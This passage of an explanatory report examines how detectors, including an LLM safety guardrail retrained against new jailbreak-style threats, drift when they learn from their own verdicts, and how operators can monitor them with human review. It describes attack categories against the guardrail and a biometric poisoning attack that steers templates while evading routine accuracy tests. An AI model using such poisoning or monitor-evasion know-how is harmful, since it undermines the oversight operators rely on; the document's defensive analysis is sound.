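A detector that meets a new threat usually errs in one direction, either missing most of it or flagging everything that resembles it. Suppose it struggles with 1,200 of 2,000 harmful examples and 400 of 2,000 harmless ones. The system keeps all 1,600 hard examples, so it has three harmful examples for every harmless one. It then adds easy examples, a quarter as many as the hard ones for the kind the detector handles worse (300 harmful) and half as many for the kind it handles better (200 harmless). This lowers the ratio of harmful to harmless examples from 3 to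 2.5. Reversing the two fractions would raise it to 3.6.

Ming and colleagues tested this reversal on two threats where the original detector failed in opposite directions.

| Examples used from the new batch | Gambling: miss rate | Gambling: false alarm rate | Role-play: miss rate | Role-play: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original detector) | 57.4% | 17.8% | 2.6% | 66.9% |
| All 4,000 | 3.1% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
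| Hard examples only | 10.1% | 8.8% | 10.6% | 3.1% |
| Hard examples, reversed mix of easy ones | 3.4% | 8.0% | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| Hard examples, Sangfor's mix of easy ones | 1.1% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 1.7% |

The reversed mix overcorrected the detector's errors. On gambling, where the original detector had missed most harmful requests, the new one flagged 8% of harmless ones. On role-play, where the original had flagged most harmless requests, the new one missed twice as many harmful ones as it did with Sangfor's mix.

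But Sangfor's mix did little better than using the whole batch. On gambling, the difference was about seven misses and two false alarms among 756 test cases, and on role-play there was almost no difference. The main benefit is a smaller training set, since the mix used only 56% to 69% of the examples. Leaving out all the easy examples did more harm than reversing the mix.

### Six rounds of updates

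The table shows the detector's F1 scores on six threats, in the order Sangfor dealt with them.

| Threat | Just before its update | Just after | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
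| Requests in mathematical symbols | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The detector didn't get worse at catching earlier threats, and its scores on general safety tests stayed about the same or rose. Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Between April and June 2026, Sangfor faced 15 new threats, and the system handled 14 without anyone taking over. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, and the models wrote poor examples in that language.

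Sangfor is evaluating its own product here. Two authors work for the company, and the lead author did the research as an intern there. They chose which six of the 15 threats to present, and the scores come from test sets, not live traffic.

They also added a more independent test, using attacks reproduced from three research papers. These sets contain only harmful prompts, so the F1 scores can be converted into miss rates, but we can't tell from them whether false alarms increased. Over the six updates, the miss rate fell from 40% to 11% for classical Chinese, from 30% to 6% for role-play and from 44% to 14% for mathematical symbols. These are large improvements, but the final detector still missed more of these attacks than of the matching ones in Sangfor's own test sets.

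The human reports matter because automatic triggers can miss errors that look ordinary. AdaptiveGuard, Yang and colleagues' system, updates itself when a prompt looks unusual. Its trigger never fired for false territorial claims or dangerous safety advice, because those prompts look ordinary, and its F1 score on the territorial claims was only 18.8. A wrong notice period with a real citation also looks ordinary, so a loop triggered by unusual outputs would probably miss it. Sangfor's design would miss it too unless somebody noticed and reported it. A bank is more likely to spot gambling advice than a property company is to spot a notice period that is a month too long.

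### Recognition systems that store what they accept

Face and typing recognition are the closest long-studied parallel to training a detector on accepted outputs. These systems compare each new sample with a *template* that represents the person's stored samples. Many add accepted samples to the template, so what they learn depends on their own earlier decisions. Here, a false pass means accepting an impostor, and a false alarm means rejecting the real user.

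People change, so a fixed template becomes less accurate. Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, with 85 people who typed the same 40 passwords every week for eight weeks. They compared four recognition methods by *equal error rate*, the error rate at the setting where false passes and false alarms are equally common. This rate ranged from 14.6% to 27.2% when the template was new and from 25.5% to 37.1% when it was seven weeks old. All four methods got worse, and their ranking stayed the same.

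*Hybrid Template Update System for Unimodal Biometric Systems* (Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi, 2012) describes two opposite ways that updating a biometric template can fail. If the system accepts an impostor's sample and stores it, the template moves towards the impostor and the system becomes more likely to accept other impostor samples. If the system stores only samples that closely resemble the old ones, it misses changes in the user and the template becomes outdated. A stricter threshold for storing samples reduces the first problem but worsens the second.

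Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues (2020), in *Are Adaptive Face Recognition Systems still Necessary?*, tested updating on daily photos that 46 people had posted of themselves, some for as long as twelve years. They started each template with five photos, updated it with one batch of later photos and tested it on the next. The table gives the average equal error rate for three ways of turning a face into numbers.

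| Face representation | No updates | Store every photo that passes | Keep only the five most typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, smaller version | 2.5% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| FaceNet, larger version | 15.8% | 16.6% | 8.9% |
| BSIF, an older hand-designed method | 16.5% | 18.3% | 7.1% |

Storing every photo that passed was slightly worse than never updating in all three cases, probably because the share of impostors in the templates kept rising. The differences are small compared with the variation between batches. Keeping only the five photos nearest the average of a person's samples cut the error rate by roughly half or more. *A novel classification-selection approach for the self updating of template-based face recognition* (2019) recommends a fixed limit like this because impostors become harder to manage as templates grow.

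This selection used no outside labels. It works if most stored photos show the right person and the impostors' photos lie further from the average. Applied to answers about leases, it would have the same weakness as CoVerRL's majority vote. If most accepted answers overlooked an amendment, the selection would remove the correct ones.

### Keeping more than one reference

Giot and colleagues tried to avoid both failures by keeping two references for each user. In one, each newly accepted sample replaces the oldest, so the reference follows recent changes but loses earlier behaviour. The other keeps every sample. The system compares each new attempt with both references and either averages the results or uses the closer match.

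They tested nine methods on typing data from 51 people, with 400 samples per person over eight sessions. Impostors made 30% of the attempts. They ranked the methods on five measures of error and added up the ranks, so a lower total is better. The two versions that combined both kinds of reference scored 17 and 18. The best method with a single reference scored 23, and never updating came last with 33. These totals show the order of the methods but not how much they differed.

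Adding a second reference doesn't automatically help. One version kept the original reference unchanged beside a growing one and used whichever was closer to the new sample. It absorbed more impostors than any other method, because an impostor had to match only one of the two. An operator who kept an old detector beside the retrained one would have the same problem if approval from either were enough, since every bad answer that either detector passed would be accepted. Requiring approval from both would instead reject every good answer that either one flagged.

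Commercial systems can also use a stronger source of labels. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) note in *Biometric Backdoors* that Apple's Face ID can update its template when it rejects a face and the person promptly enters the correct passcode. The passcode provides an outside label for the rejected sample, so the system can correct a false alarm, which it can't do by training on accepted samples alone.

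### Can an outsider steer the updates?

Lovisotto and colleagues showed that an outsider can deliberately exploit a system that learns from the samples it accepts. By submitting samples that the system accepts, the outsider can gradually change a user's template until the system accepts the outsider too. The real user can still log in and the ordinary error rates hardly change, so a routine accuracy test is unlikely to reveal the attack.

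The researchers tested a defence that compares the direction of successive updates. Steering has to move the template towards one particular person, whereas ordinary changes tend to be less consistent. By the second sample, the defence had detected more than 99% of the attempts.

The defence can mistake real changes for an attack, because they can also be consistent, for example when a user grows a beard. Its equal error rate was about 4% to 8% for changes in age, pose and facial hair, and 11% to 15% when users wore glasses. If one in 1,000 updates were part of an attack, a false alarm rate of 7% would produce about 70 false alarms for every real attack. Rejecting all the flagged updates would also stop the template from adapting to some real changes in the user's appearance.

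These studies did not include a language-model loop, but such a loop probably has a similar weakness, because users can influence what enters its store through their requests. Ming and colleagues say they keep human confirmation partly because it makes their system hard to poison.

### When a false alarm makes itself come true

A medical prediction can change the outcome it predicts, whereas a wrong verdict in a recognition system changes what the system stores but not who the person is. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) studies a model that predicts which intensive care patients will die. If the model wrongly predicts death and the doctors believe it, they may provide comfort care instead of treatment. The patient may die as a result, and the hospital's records would then show the prediction as correct.

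The study is a simulation based on real records of about 31,000 intensive care stays in Boston from 1996 to 2019. No real doctor acted on the predictions. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death and a simulated doctor acted on that prediction, the researchers changed the recorded outcome from survival to death and used that label in the next update.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would die even with treatment. The model correctly predicts 70 of those deaths and wrongly predicts the deaths of 180 patients who would have survived, a false alarm rate of 20%. If doctors always follow it, the records look like this:

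| | With normal treatment | After doctors follow the model |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 280 |
| Deaths the model predicted | 70 (70%) | 250 (89%) |
| False alarms | 180 | 0 |

The model now appears never to raise a false alarm, and updating it on these records trains it to predict death for more patients like the 180. Adam and colleagues found that when doctors followed every prediction, the false alarm rate rose with each update. In one experiment, a common accuracy measure called AUC stayed stable because it measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and the ranking hardly changed even as the model classified more and more survivors as likely to die.

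In another experiment, a model trained on records from 1996 and 1997 and never updated did much worse than one updated every year on the true labels, but better than one updated every year on the altered labels. Updating on the altered labels did less harm when the simulated doctors sometimes ignored the model.

In the example, the share of recorded deaths that the model predicted rose from 70% to 89%. The researchers propose checking for such a jump after the hospital starts using the model. In their simulations, 20 to 440 new cases were enough to detect the effect, depending on the initial false alarm rate and the amount of training data.

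### What slowed the damage?

The same team extended the work with a second set of simulations in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022). They mostly assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm changes the recorded outcome.

Keeping the original records in the training set helped. For example, a hospital might start with 1,000 correctly labelled records and add 1,000 more at each update, 180 of them wrongly labelled. If it keeps everything, 9% of the training labels are wrong after the first update and 14% after the fourth. If it trains only on the newest 1,000, 18% are wrong after every update. In the simulations, frequent updates did clearly more harm than occasional ones when the system discarded old data, but not when it kept all of it. The original records only dilute the errors, though, and they do so less as new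 records accumulate.

More powerful models could be more vulnerable to wrong labels. A large neural network eventually did better than a simple statistical model when the labels were true, but it deteriorated faster when the labels were altered and the initial false alarm rate was 20%, because it could learn the wrong labels more precisely. Standard techniques that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely reduced the damage. Detectors built from language models are far larger than any model in these tests, so they may need the same precautions, although nobody has tested this here.

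Automatic methods for finding wrong labels mostly worked poorly. In a data set on incomes, three of them could find randomly wrong labels but had more trouble with wrong labels that came from the model's own errors. In a data set on credit risk, none found the model's errors better than chance. The method that worked best on the hospital records was a crude rule that left out every new case in which the model had predicted death. In the 2020 study, this was nearly as good as removing all the wrong labels and no others.

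Adam and colleagues compared two ways of halving the number of false alarms that enter the data. A stricter threshold removed mainly borderline errors. Keeping the threshold but correcting a random half of the errors also removed some that the model was confident about, and this led to less damage in the long run. An operator with a limited budget for expert review may therefore gain more from checking some confident verdicts than from checking only borderline ones.

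### When a correct warning looks like a mistake

Interventions can also hide a model's successes. If a model correctly predicts that a patient is in danger and doctors save the patient, the records show that someone predicted to die survived. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, show mathematically that updating a risk score without allowing for the actions it prompted makes its predictions inaccurate. University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a Mount Sinai study, also a simulation, in which retraining could improve a model at first and later, for this reason, make it worse.

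Both effects could occur in the contract system. If the detector wrongly passes "ninety days" and employees copy it into the company's lease register, a detector that later checks answers against the register would find support for the error. The other effect could occur if the detector correctly flags risky answers, lawyers fix them, and the company records only that no dispute followed. A new detector trained on those outcomes could learn that such answers are safe. Recording who changed an answer, and when, would let the operator leave these cases out of retraining or treat them separately.

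### How far do these cases apply to language models?

Each case resembles a different part of the loop.

| Case | What it shares with the full loop | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sangfor's guardrail | Repeated retraining of a live language-model detector | People confirm each threat, and the labels don't come from the detector's approvals |
| Face and typing recognition | Learning from accepted samples | Each template describes one person, and no generator adapts to the system |
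| Hospital simulations | Errors that change later training labels | The errors are false alarms, and the doctors are simulated |

Together they are good evidence that these mechanisms can operate outside the theory, but an operator can't use them to predict how quickly a language-model loop would drift. A face system compares samples with one person whose appearance changes gradually, whereas a contract system handles new questions and documents every day. Also, in a loop that rewards prompts for passing, outputs can change in response to the detector. The faces didn't, and neither did the jailbreaks in Piet and colleagues' archive.

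Published cases may also make these systems look better than they are. Companies have more reason to describe an updating system that works than one they had to switch off, and candid accounts of failure such as Wahi's are rare. The small number of reported failures is therefore weak evidence that live loops seldom fail.

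## How can an operator notice drift and keep the loop tied to the truth?

Operators can notice harmful drift most reliably by having experts check a random sample of outputs in every period, including some the detector flagged. The loop's own figures, such as the pass rate, can improve while more faulty answers reach users. A few hundred reviews can reveal a large rise in faults, but confirming a small improvement takes thousands.

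### Why the usual dashboard misleads

The easiest figures to collect are the pass rate, the number of attempts per accepted answer, and how often a retrained detector agrees with its predecessor. The earlier example of retraining on self-labels shows how these figures mislead. Of its 1,000 outputs, 800 were sound, 160 had a familiar fault and 40 had an unfamiliar one.

| | Original detector | First retraining | Second retraining |
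|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 79.2% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Attempts per accepted answer | 1.26 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Agreement with the previous detector | | 93.6% | 100% |
| False passes | 32 | 40 | 40 |

All three dashboard figures improve even though the detector passes a quarter more faulty outputs. More answers pass, and in fewer attempts, because retraining removed the false alarms. Agreement is perfect because the verdicts have stopped changing, whether or not they are correct.

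Average scores from the detector have the same weakness, because a detector can improve a system and still be unable to measure the improvement. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) studied search systems with Umbrela, a language model that rates how relevant a document is. Human assessors judged the search results to be better after they were reordered by Umbrela's ratings. But when Umbrela also scored the reordered results, twelve systems received more than 0.95 out of 1, while their scores based on human ratings were between 0.68 and 0.72. The human and automatic scores disagreed about which of two systems was better for 18% of pairs, more than twice as often as before.

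An operator might try to correct the pass rate using the detector's known error rates. With a miss rate *m* and a false alarm rate *a*, the share of sound outputs is

(pass rate − *m*) / (1 − *a* − *m*).

If *m* is 10%, *a* is 5% and the pass rate rises to 84%, the formula gives 87% sound outputs, or a fault rate of 13%. But if the detector now misses 40% of faults, the true fault rate is still 20%, and the apparent improvement in the answers comes from the detector getting worse.

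Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) show in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* that this correction generally fails when error rates differ between the outputs used to measure them and the outputs being corrected. They cite an analysis in which three judges of web agents rejected 12% to 16% of successful runs among the shortest third of runs, and 52% to 82% among the longest third. In the paper's own simulation of four agents, the correction was off by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 trials. Estimates that included random human review had a bias of less than 0.3 points.

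### What to measure instead

Four measures don't rely on the current detector's verdicts being right.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random review of accepted outputs | Faults that reach users, whatever their cause | False alarms, and faults that reviewers overlook |
| Random review of flagged outputs | False alarms, including permanent ones | Faults that reach users |
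| Fixed test set with expert labels | Changes in the detector | New kinds of question or fault, and changes in the generator |
| Frozen old detector beside the new one | Outputs on which retraining changed the verdict | Errors that both detectors make |

The measures are most useful in combination. Suppose the pass rate rises from 78% to 84%, for one of the three reasons described earlier.

| What happened | New detector passes | Old detector passes | Faults among accepted outputs |
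|---|---|---|---|
| The answers improved | 84% | 84% | 1.5% |
| The detector became more lenient | 84% | 78% | 9.5% |
| The answers moved into blind spots | 84% | 84% | 9.5% |

The reviewers' figure shows whether users are better or worse off. If they are worse off, the old detector's pass rate shows whether retraining is the cause. If the old detector also passes 84%, both detectors miss the same errors, and going back to the old one won't help.

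Operators can estimate the detector's error rates on current traffic by reviewing samples of both accepted and flagged outputs. Suppose the detector accepts 780 first attempts and flags 220, and reviewers estimate from the samples that 2.6% of the accepted outputs and 82% of the flagged ones are faulty. The detector has then accepted about 20 faulty outputs and flagged about 180, so it misses about 10% of faulty outputs.

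Reviewers can make the same errors as the detector. A reviewer who sees "ninety days, clause 14" may find the clause and approve the answer, just as the detector did. Dietz and colleagues warn of this rubber-stamp effect when people trust a model's labels. The reviewer should therefore get the question and all the documents without the detector's verdict, and work out the notice period before reading the answer, although this takes longer than checking a citation.

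### How a fixed test set ages

A fixed test set makes detectors from different months comparable, because every detector is tested on the same cases. But its results become less relevant as the inputs change. Suppose the detector misses 10% of faults in answers about leases and 50% in answers about franchise agreements. If the test set contains only leases, it will keep showing a miss rate of 10%. Once franchise questions produce 30% of the faults and lease questions the rest, the real rate is 22%.

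The correct answers can also change. If the landlord and the company amend a lease, an answer that an expert labelled sound last year may now be faulty.

Reusing the same test set is another problem, because picking the detector version that scores best on it brings back the winner's curse. In its 2024 guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about it.

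An operator can keep the old set for comparison, add a batch of recent cases each period, and score each batch separately. The drawback is that these cases can't be used for training.

Comparing two detectors takes fewer labels than measuring the accuracy of either one. As *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) explains for model updates in general, labels are informative for this comparison only where the old and new models disagree. If both detectors pass an output, they are both right or both wrong, so labeling it can't show which is better. If they disagree on 5% of 2,000 outputs, only 100 need a label. The operator has to run both detectors on all the traffic, and the comparison doesn't reveal how many errors they share.

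### How many outputs should experts review?

To detect a change in the share of faults between two periods, an operator needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

reviewed outputs in each period. Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares in the two periods. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size, which statisticians call 80% power.

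| Change in the share of faults | Reviews in each period | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% to 3.5% | 4,600 | 380 hours |
| 2.5% to 5% | 900 | 75 hours |
| 2.5% to 10% | 160 | 13 hours |

These numbers hardly depend on traffic. At 5,000 answers a day, the contract system would need about fifty lawyers to review every answer, but 900 reviews a month is only 30 a day, which takes two and a half hours.

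Detecting serious harm takes far fewer reviews than confirming a modest improvement. In the example where the pass rate rises to 84%, detecting a rise in faults from 2.6% to 9.5% takes about 180 reviews in each period, while confirming a fall from 2.6% to 1.5% takes about 2,600. Finding no significant change in a small sample is therefore not evidence that the answers have improved.

The formula assumes that the reviewed outputs are independent, but several answers that overlook the same amendment are closer to one error than to several. With ten reviewed answers per lease and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the operator needs 1.9 times as many reviews, or about 1,700 instead of 900. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on tasks from 40 software repositories. Treating tasks from the same repository as independent led the analysis to wrongly find a difference in 18.8%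 of trials, compared with 3.5% when it accounted for the grouping.

Frequent checks also cause false alarms in the monitoring itself, because an ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for only a single look at the data. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated such intervals after each of 3,000 cases, the intervals contained the true value at every look in only 53.5% of trials. A *confidence sequence*, which is wider and designed for repeated looks, did so in 99.5% of trials.

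That guarantee applies only while the system stays the same. The operator has to restart the count after changing the prompt or detector. At 30 reviews a day, 900 reviews take a month, so an operator who changes the prompt every few days can measure only the average of many versions.

### Reviewing doubtful outputs more often

An operator may want to spend more review time on outputs that are likely to be faulty. This finds more faults per hour, but it makes the fault rate among reviewed outputs higher than the rate among all outputs. The operator can correct for this by weighting each reviewed output by one divided by its chance of selection.

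| Accepted answers | Number | Chance of review | Reviewed | Faults found | Weight | Estimated faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About amended leases | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 30 | 5 | 150 |
| All others | 9,000 | 5% | 450 | 9 | 20 | 180 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 650 | 39 | | 330 |

Of the reviewed answers, 6.0% are faulty, but the weighted estimate for all accepted answers is 3.3%. The system must select cases at random within each group and record the chance each one had of being selected. Weighting can't correct for outputs that have no chance of review. Very small chances also make the estimate unreliable, because one fault found in a group with a 1% chance of review adds 100 faults to the estimated total.

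Ameur and colleagues show that the estimate is most precise when each output's chance of review is proportional to the uncertainty about it, with a minimum chance for all. An output with a 50% predicted chance of being faulty should be about 3.6 times as likely to be reviewed as one with a 2% chance. But in their simulation, giving all outputs an equal chance of review raised the variance of the estimate by only about 8%. Targeted review is more useful for finding faults to train on than for measuring how common they are.

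A model's predictions can also make the estimate more precise. The model predicts the chance of a fault for every output. The operator averages these predictions, then adds the weighted average difference between the reviewers' findings and the predictions. If the average prediction is 2.0% and the weighted average difference is 1.3 points, the estimate is 3.3%. Poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with human review of 5% to 15% of cases. The method's guarantee held even when all the judges failed together on about 8% of the cases.

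An operator could instead have the reviewers measure a judge's error rates and let the judge score everything else. According to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), the better choice depends on how well the judge separates correct outputs from incorrect ones and on the relative costs. In a loop that keeps changing its prompts and detector, direct review seems safer because the judge's error rates may change too.

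### Why alarms can't replace random review

Some systems ask for labels only after an automatic alarm. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested this approach on safety classifiers in 100 episodes of drift. The system repaired the classifier in 79 of them, using at most 1,200 labels each. But without an alarm, nobody reviews the classifier, so the operator can't confirm that it is still working.

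*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) describes a compromise in which the system reserves some labels for periodic checks and requests a short burst of up to five per batch when the evidence is surprising. It also corrects for some items being more likely to be selected than others. A contract system could similarly review a small sample each day and add reviews after an alarm.

More analysis of old records can't replace missing labels either. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) constructs cases in which the same audit records are consistent with different outcomes in use, so no method can tell from the records which outcome is the true one. If the operator has no labels for a required group, the paper's monitor returns "cannot determine". An operator who has never reviewed a flagged output likewise can't determine the false alarm rate.

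### Are user complaints good labels?

User complaints can serve as labels from outside the loop, and they take the operator little effort to collect. But their number depends on how easily users notice faults and whether they report them. Suppose 20 of 780 accepted answers are faulty and users report a quarter of the faults, producing 5 complaints. Later, 80 of 840 are faulty, but the faults are more convincing and users report only one in twenty. Complaints then fall to 4 even though the number of faults has quadrupled.

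Treating a lack of complaints as approval is also a mistake. If 5% of accepted answers are faulty and users report a fifth of the faults, 4.0% of the answers without a complaint are still faulty. If users report 90% of the faults, the figure is 0.5%. Both figures assume that nobody complains about a sound answer. Silence from most users is therefore weak evidence that an answer is sound, though it is good evidence when the user is careful.

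*SURF* (Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to tell these users apart. In its simulation, a classifier labels images of handwritten digits, and several users can correct each label. The system records a user who doesn't respond as agreeing with the classifier. SURF estimates how often each user is too busy to respond from that user's apparent agreement with labels that are probably wrong. If the classifier is right 80% of the time, an accurate user who always responds should agree with it 80% of the time. A user who appears to agree 90% of the time is probably silent about half the time, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. SURF then gives that user's apparent agreement less weight. It estimated the true labels better than standard methods that don't account for silence.

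The method needs feedback from several users on the same cases, but usually only one employee reads an answer about a lease. An earlier paper, *Some people aren't worth listening to* (Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues, 2019), studied this situation. It gave each user a trust score based on how often the user's labels matched the classifier's, and ignored feedback from users with low scores. This can filter out careless users, but it uses the detector to judge the people who are supposed to correct it. If a lawyer who specialises in amended leases keeps correcting the same error, the system could classify the lawyer as unreliable.

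Feedback can also miss some of a detector's errors. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a tool that warns when a coding assistant drifts from the user's instructions. Users mark warnings as right or wrong, and the tool uses these marks to adjust its detector. The marks can correct false alarms, but they don't reveal drift that the detector missed, because users only mark warnings. The tool tests each update before adopting it, but it uses the same 100 artificial prompts that Wang used to set its thresholds.

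An operator can use complaints to discover new kinds of fault, have someone confirm each complaint before training on it, and leave answers without complaints unlabelled. Reviewing a random sample of answers shows how many faults users don't report. If the review suggests there were 330 faults in total and users correctly reported 33, then users report about one fault in ten.

### Which design choices have the best evidence?

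Nobody has published a test of these choices in a complete loop, so the grades below rate the evidence about individual parts of the loop. "Strong" means several direct results agree, "moderate" means the direct evidence is narrow, and "weak" means the support is mainly reasoning.

| Choice | Grade | Basis | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original human labels in training | Moderate | Malware tests and hospital simulations | Some labels go out of date |
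| Add outside labels in every round | Strong | A mathematical limit on bias, and most of the lasting successes | About 17 hours of expert time for 200 labels |
| Store rejected attempts | Weak | Arithmetic, without a direct test | Storage, and more private data to protect |
| Send some flagged outputs to reviewers | Moderate | Theory and lending studies | About 8 hours for 100 outputs |
| Cap retries and allow no answer | Strong | Tests on mathematics and code | Some requests need a person |
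| Use separate data for ranking prompts and for retraining | Weak | Related evidence on reused test cases | Fewer cases for each purpose |
| Test independently before release, with rollback ready | Moderate | Experience in working systems, without a comparison group | Delay, and upkeep of the test set and old versions |

The operator has to keep the original human labels up to date. When a lease changes, for example, the operator has to correct or remove the labels that depend on it. Otherwise, retraining would teach the detector facts that are no longer true.

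New outside labels should include a random sample, because Taori and Hashimoto's limit on bias assumes that the human labels are representative. Labels from complaints alone would mostly cover faults that users notice. The 900 monthly reviews can measure that month's fault rate and train the next detector, but they can't also test that detector.

Storing rejected attempts is sensible despite the weak evidence, because storage costs little and the operator can't recover discarded attempts later. Each record should include the verdict, complaint, attempt number, and prompt and detector versions. If a case was reviewed, its record should also include its chance of being selected for review.

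Even a small review of flagged outputs can be useful. If 18% of flagged outputs are sound, the share found in a sample of 100 will usually be within about 8 points of that figure.

A cap on retries leaves some requests for people to handle. In the earlier example, 11 of 1,000 requests remained unanswered after three attempts. At 5,000 requests a day, that leaves 55 for the company's lawyers, or nearly five hours of work at five minutes each. If that is too much, the operator can improve document retrieval or raise the cap for requests where an error would do little harm.

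Using separate data for ranking and retraining should prevent one lucky or misleading set of outputs from influencing both the prompt and the detector. The operator should divide the data by lease, not by answer, so that different attempts at the same question don't end up on both sides. Separation doesn't help if the labels in both sets come from the detector's own verdicts, because the same blind spot affects both.

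### Testing a new detector before release

Before releasing a new detector, the operator should compare it with both the original and the latest version. The FDA's 2024 guidance recommends this for medical devices. Comparing it only with the latest version would let small losses add up. If each update is allowed to raise the miss rate by one percentage point, ten updates could raise it from 10% to 20% without failing a test.

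The test also has to contain enough faults. With 200 known faults and a miss rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so a small decline can easily go unnoticed. Mechanical checks and planted impossible cases can catch broken versions before experts spend time on them.

To roll back a faulty update, the operator has to reinstall the old detector, restore the threshold and prompt used with it, and set aside the outputs that the faulty version accepted. If those outputs stay in the training store or in the prompt as example answers, the error can return. Recording the detector version with every output lets the operator identify which ones to set aside.

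### What the rules require

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they are put on the market or into service. Developers must eliminate or minimize the risk that possibly biased outputs feed into the system's later inputs, and take suitable measures against any such loops. The article doesn't prescribe a sample size, a review schedule or a particular design, or specify whether periodic retraining by staff counts as continuing to learn.

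These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to the following dates:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education and credit assessment. The previous date was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems that fall under the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those for medical devices.

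Systems already in use before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A tool that answers questions about a company's warehouse leases would probably not be high-risk, but a similar loop that screens job applicants could be.

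In the United States, the FDA lets makers of medical devices agree on future updates in advance. Under the current edition of its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), the manufacturer submits a plan that describes the intended changes, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely effects. If the FDA approves the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

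The December 2024 edition recommends keeping test data away from the people and processes that develop the model, and defining the criteria for success beforehand. If an update fails its test and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update. The guidance also covers monitoring after release and plans for returning to an earlier version. It allows automatic updates but suggests limiting what they may change.

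One of its examples is a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The approved plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the share of real emergencies it detects doesn't fall by more than a set margin. After another retraining, the model can also predict emergencies before they begin. The plan didn't cover this ability, so the manufacturer needs a new application to advertise it.

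The guidance applies only to medical devices and isn't legally binding, although some of the laws it refers to are. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that most makers of AI-enabled devices studied from 2023 to 2025 had no predetermined change control plan (PCCP).
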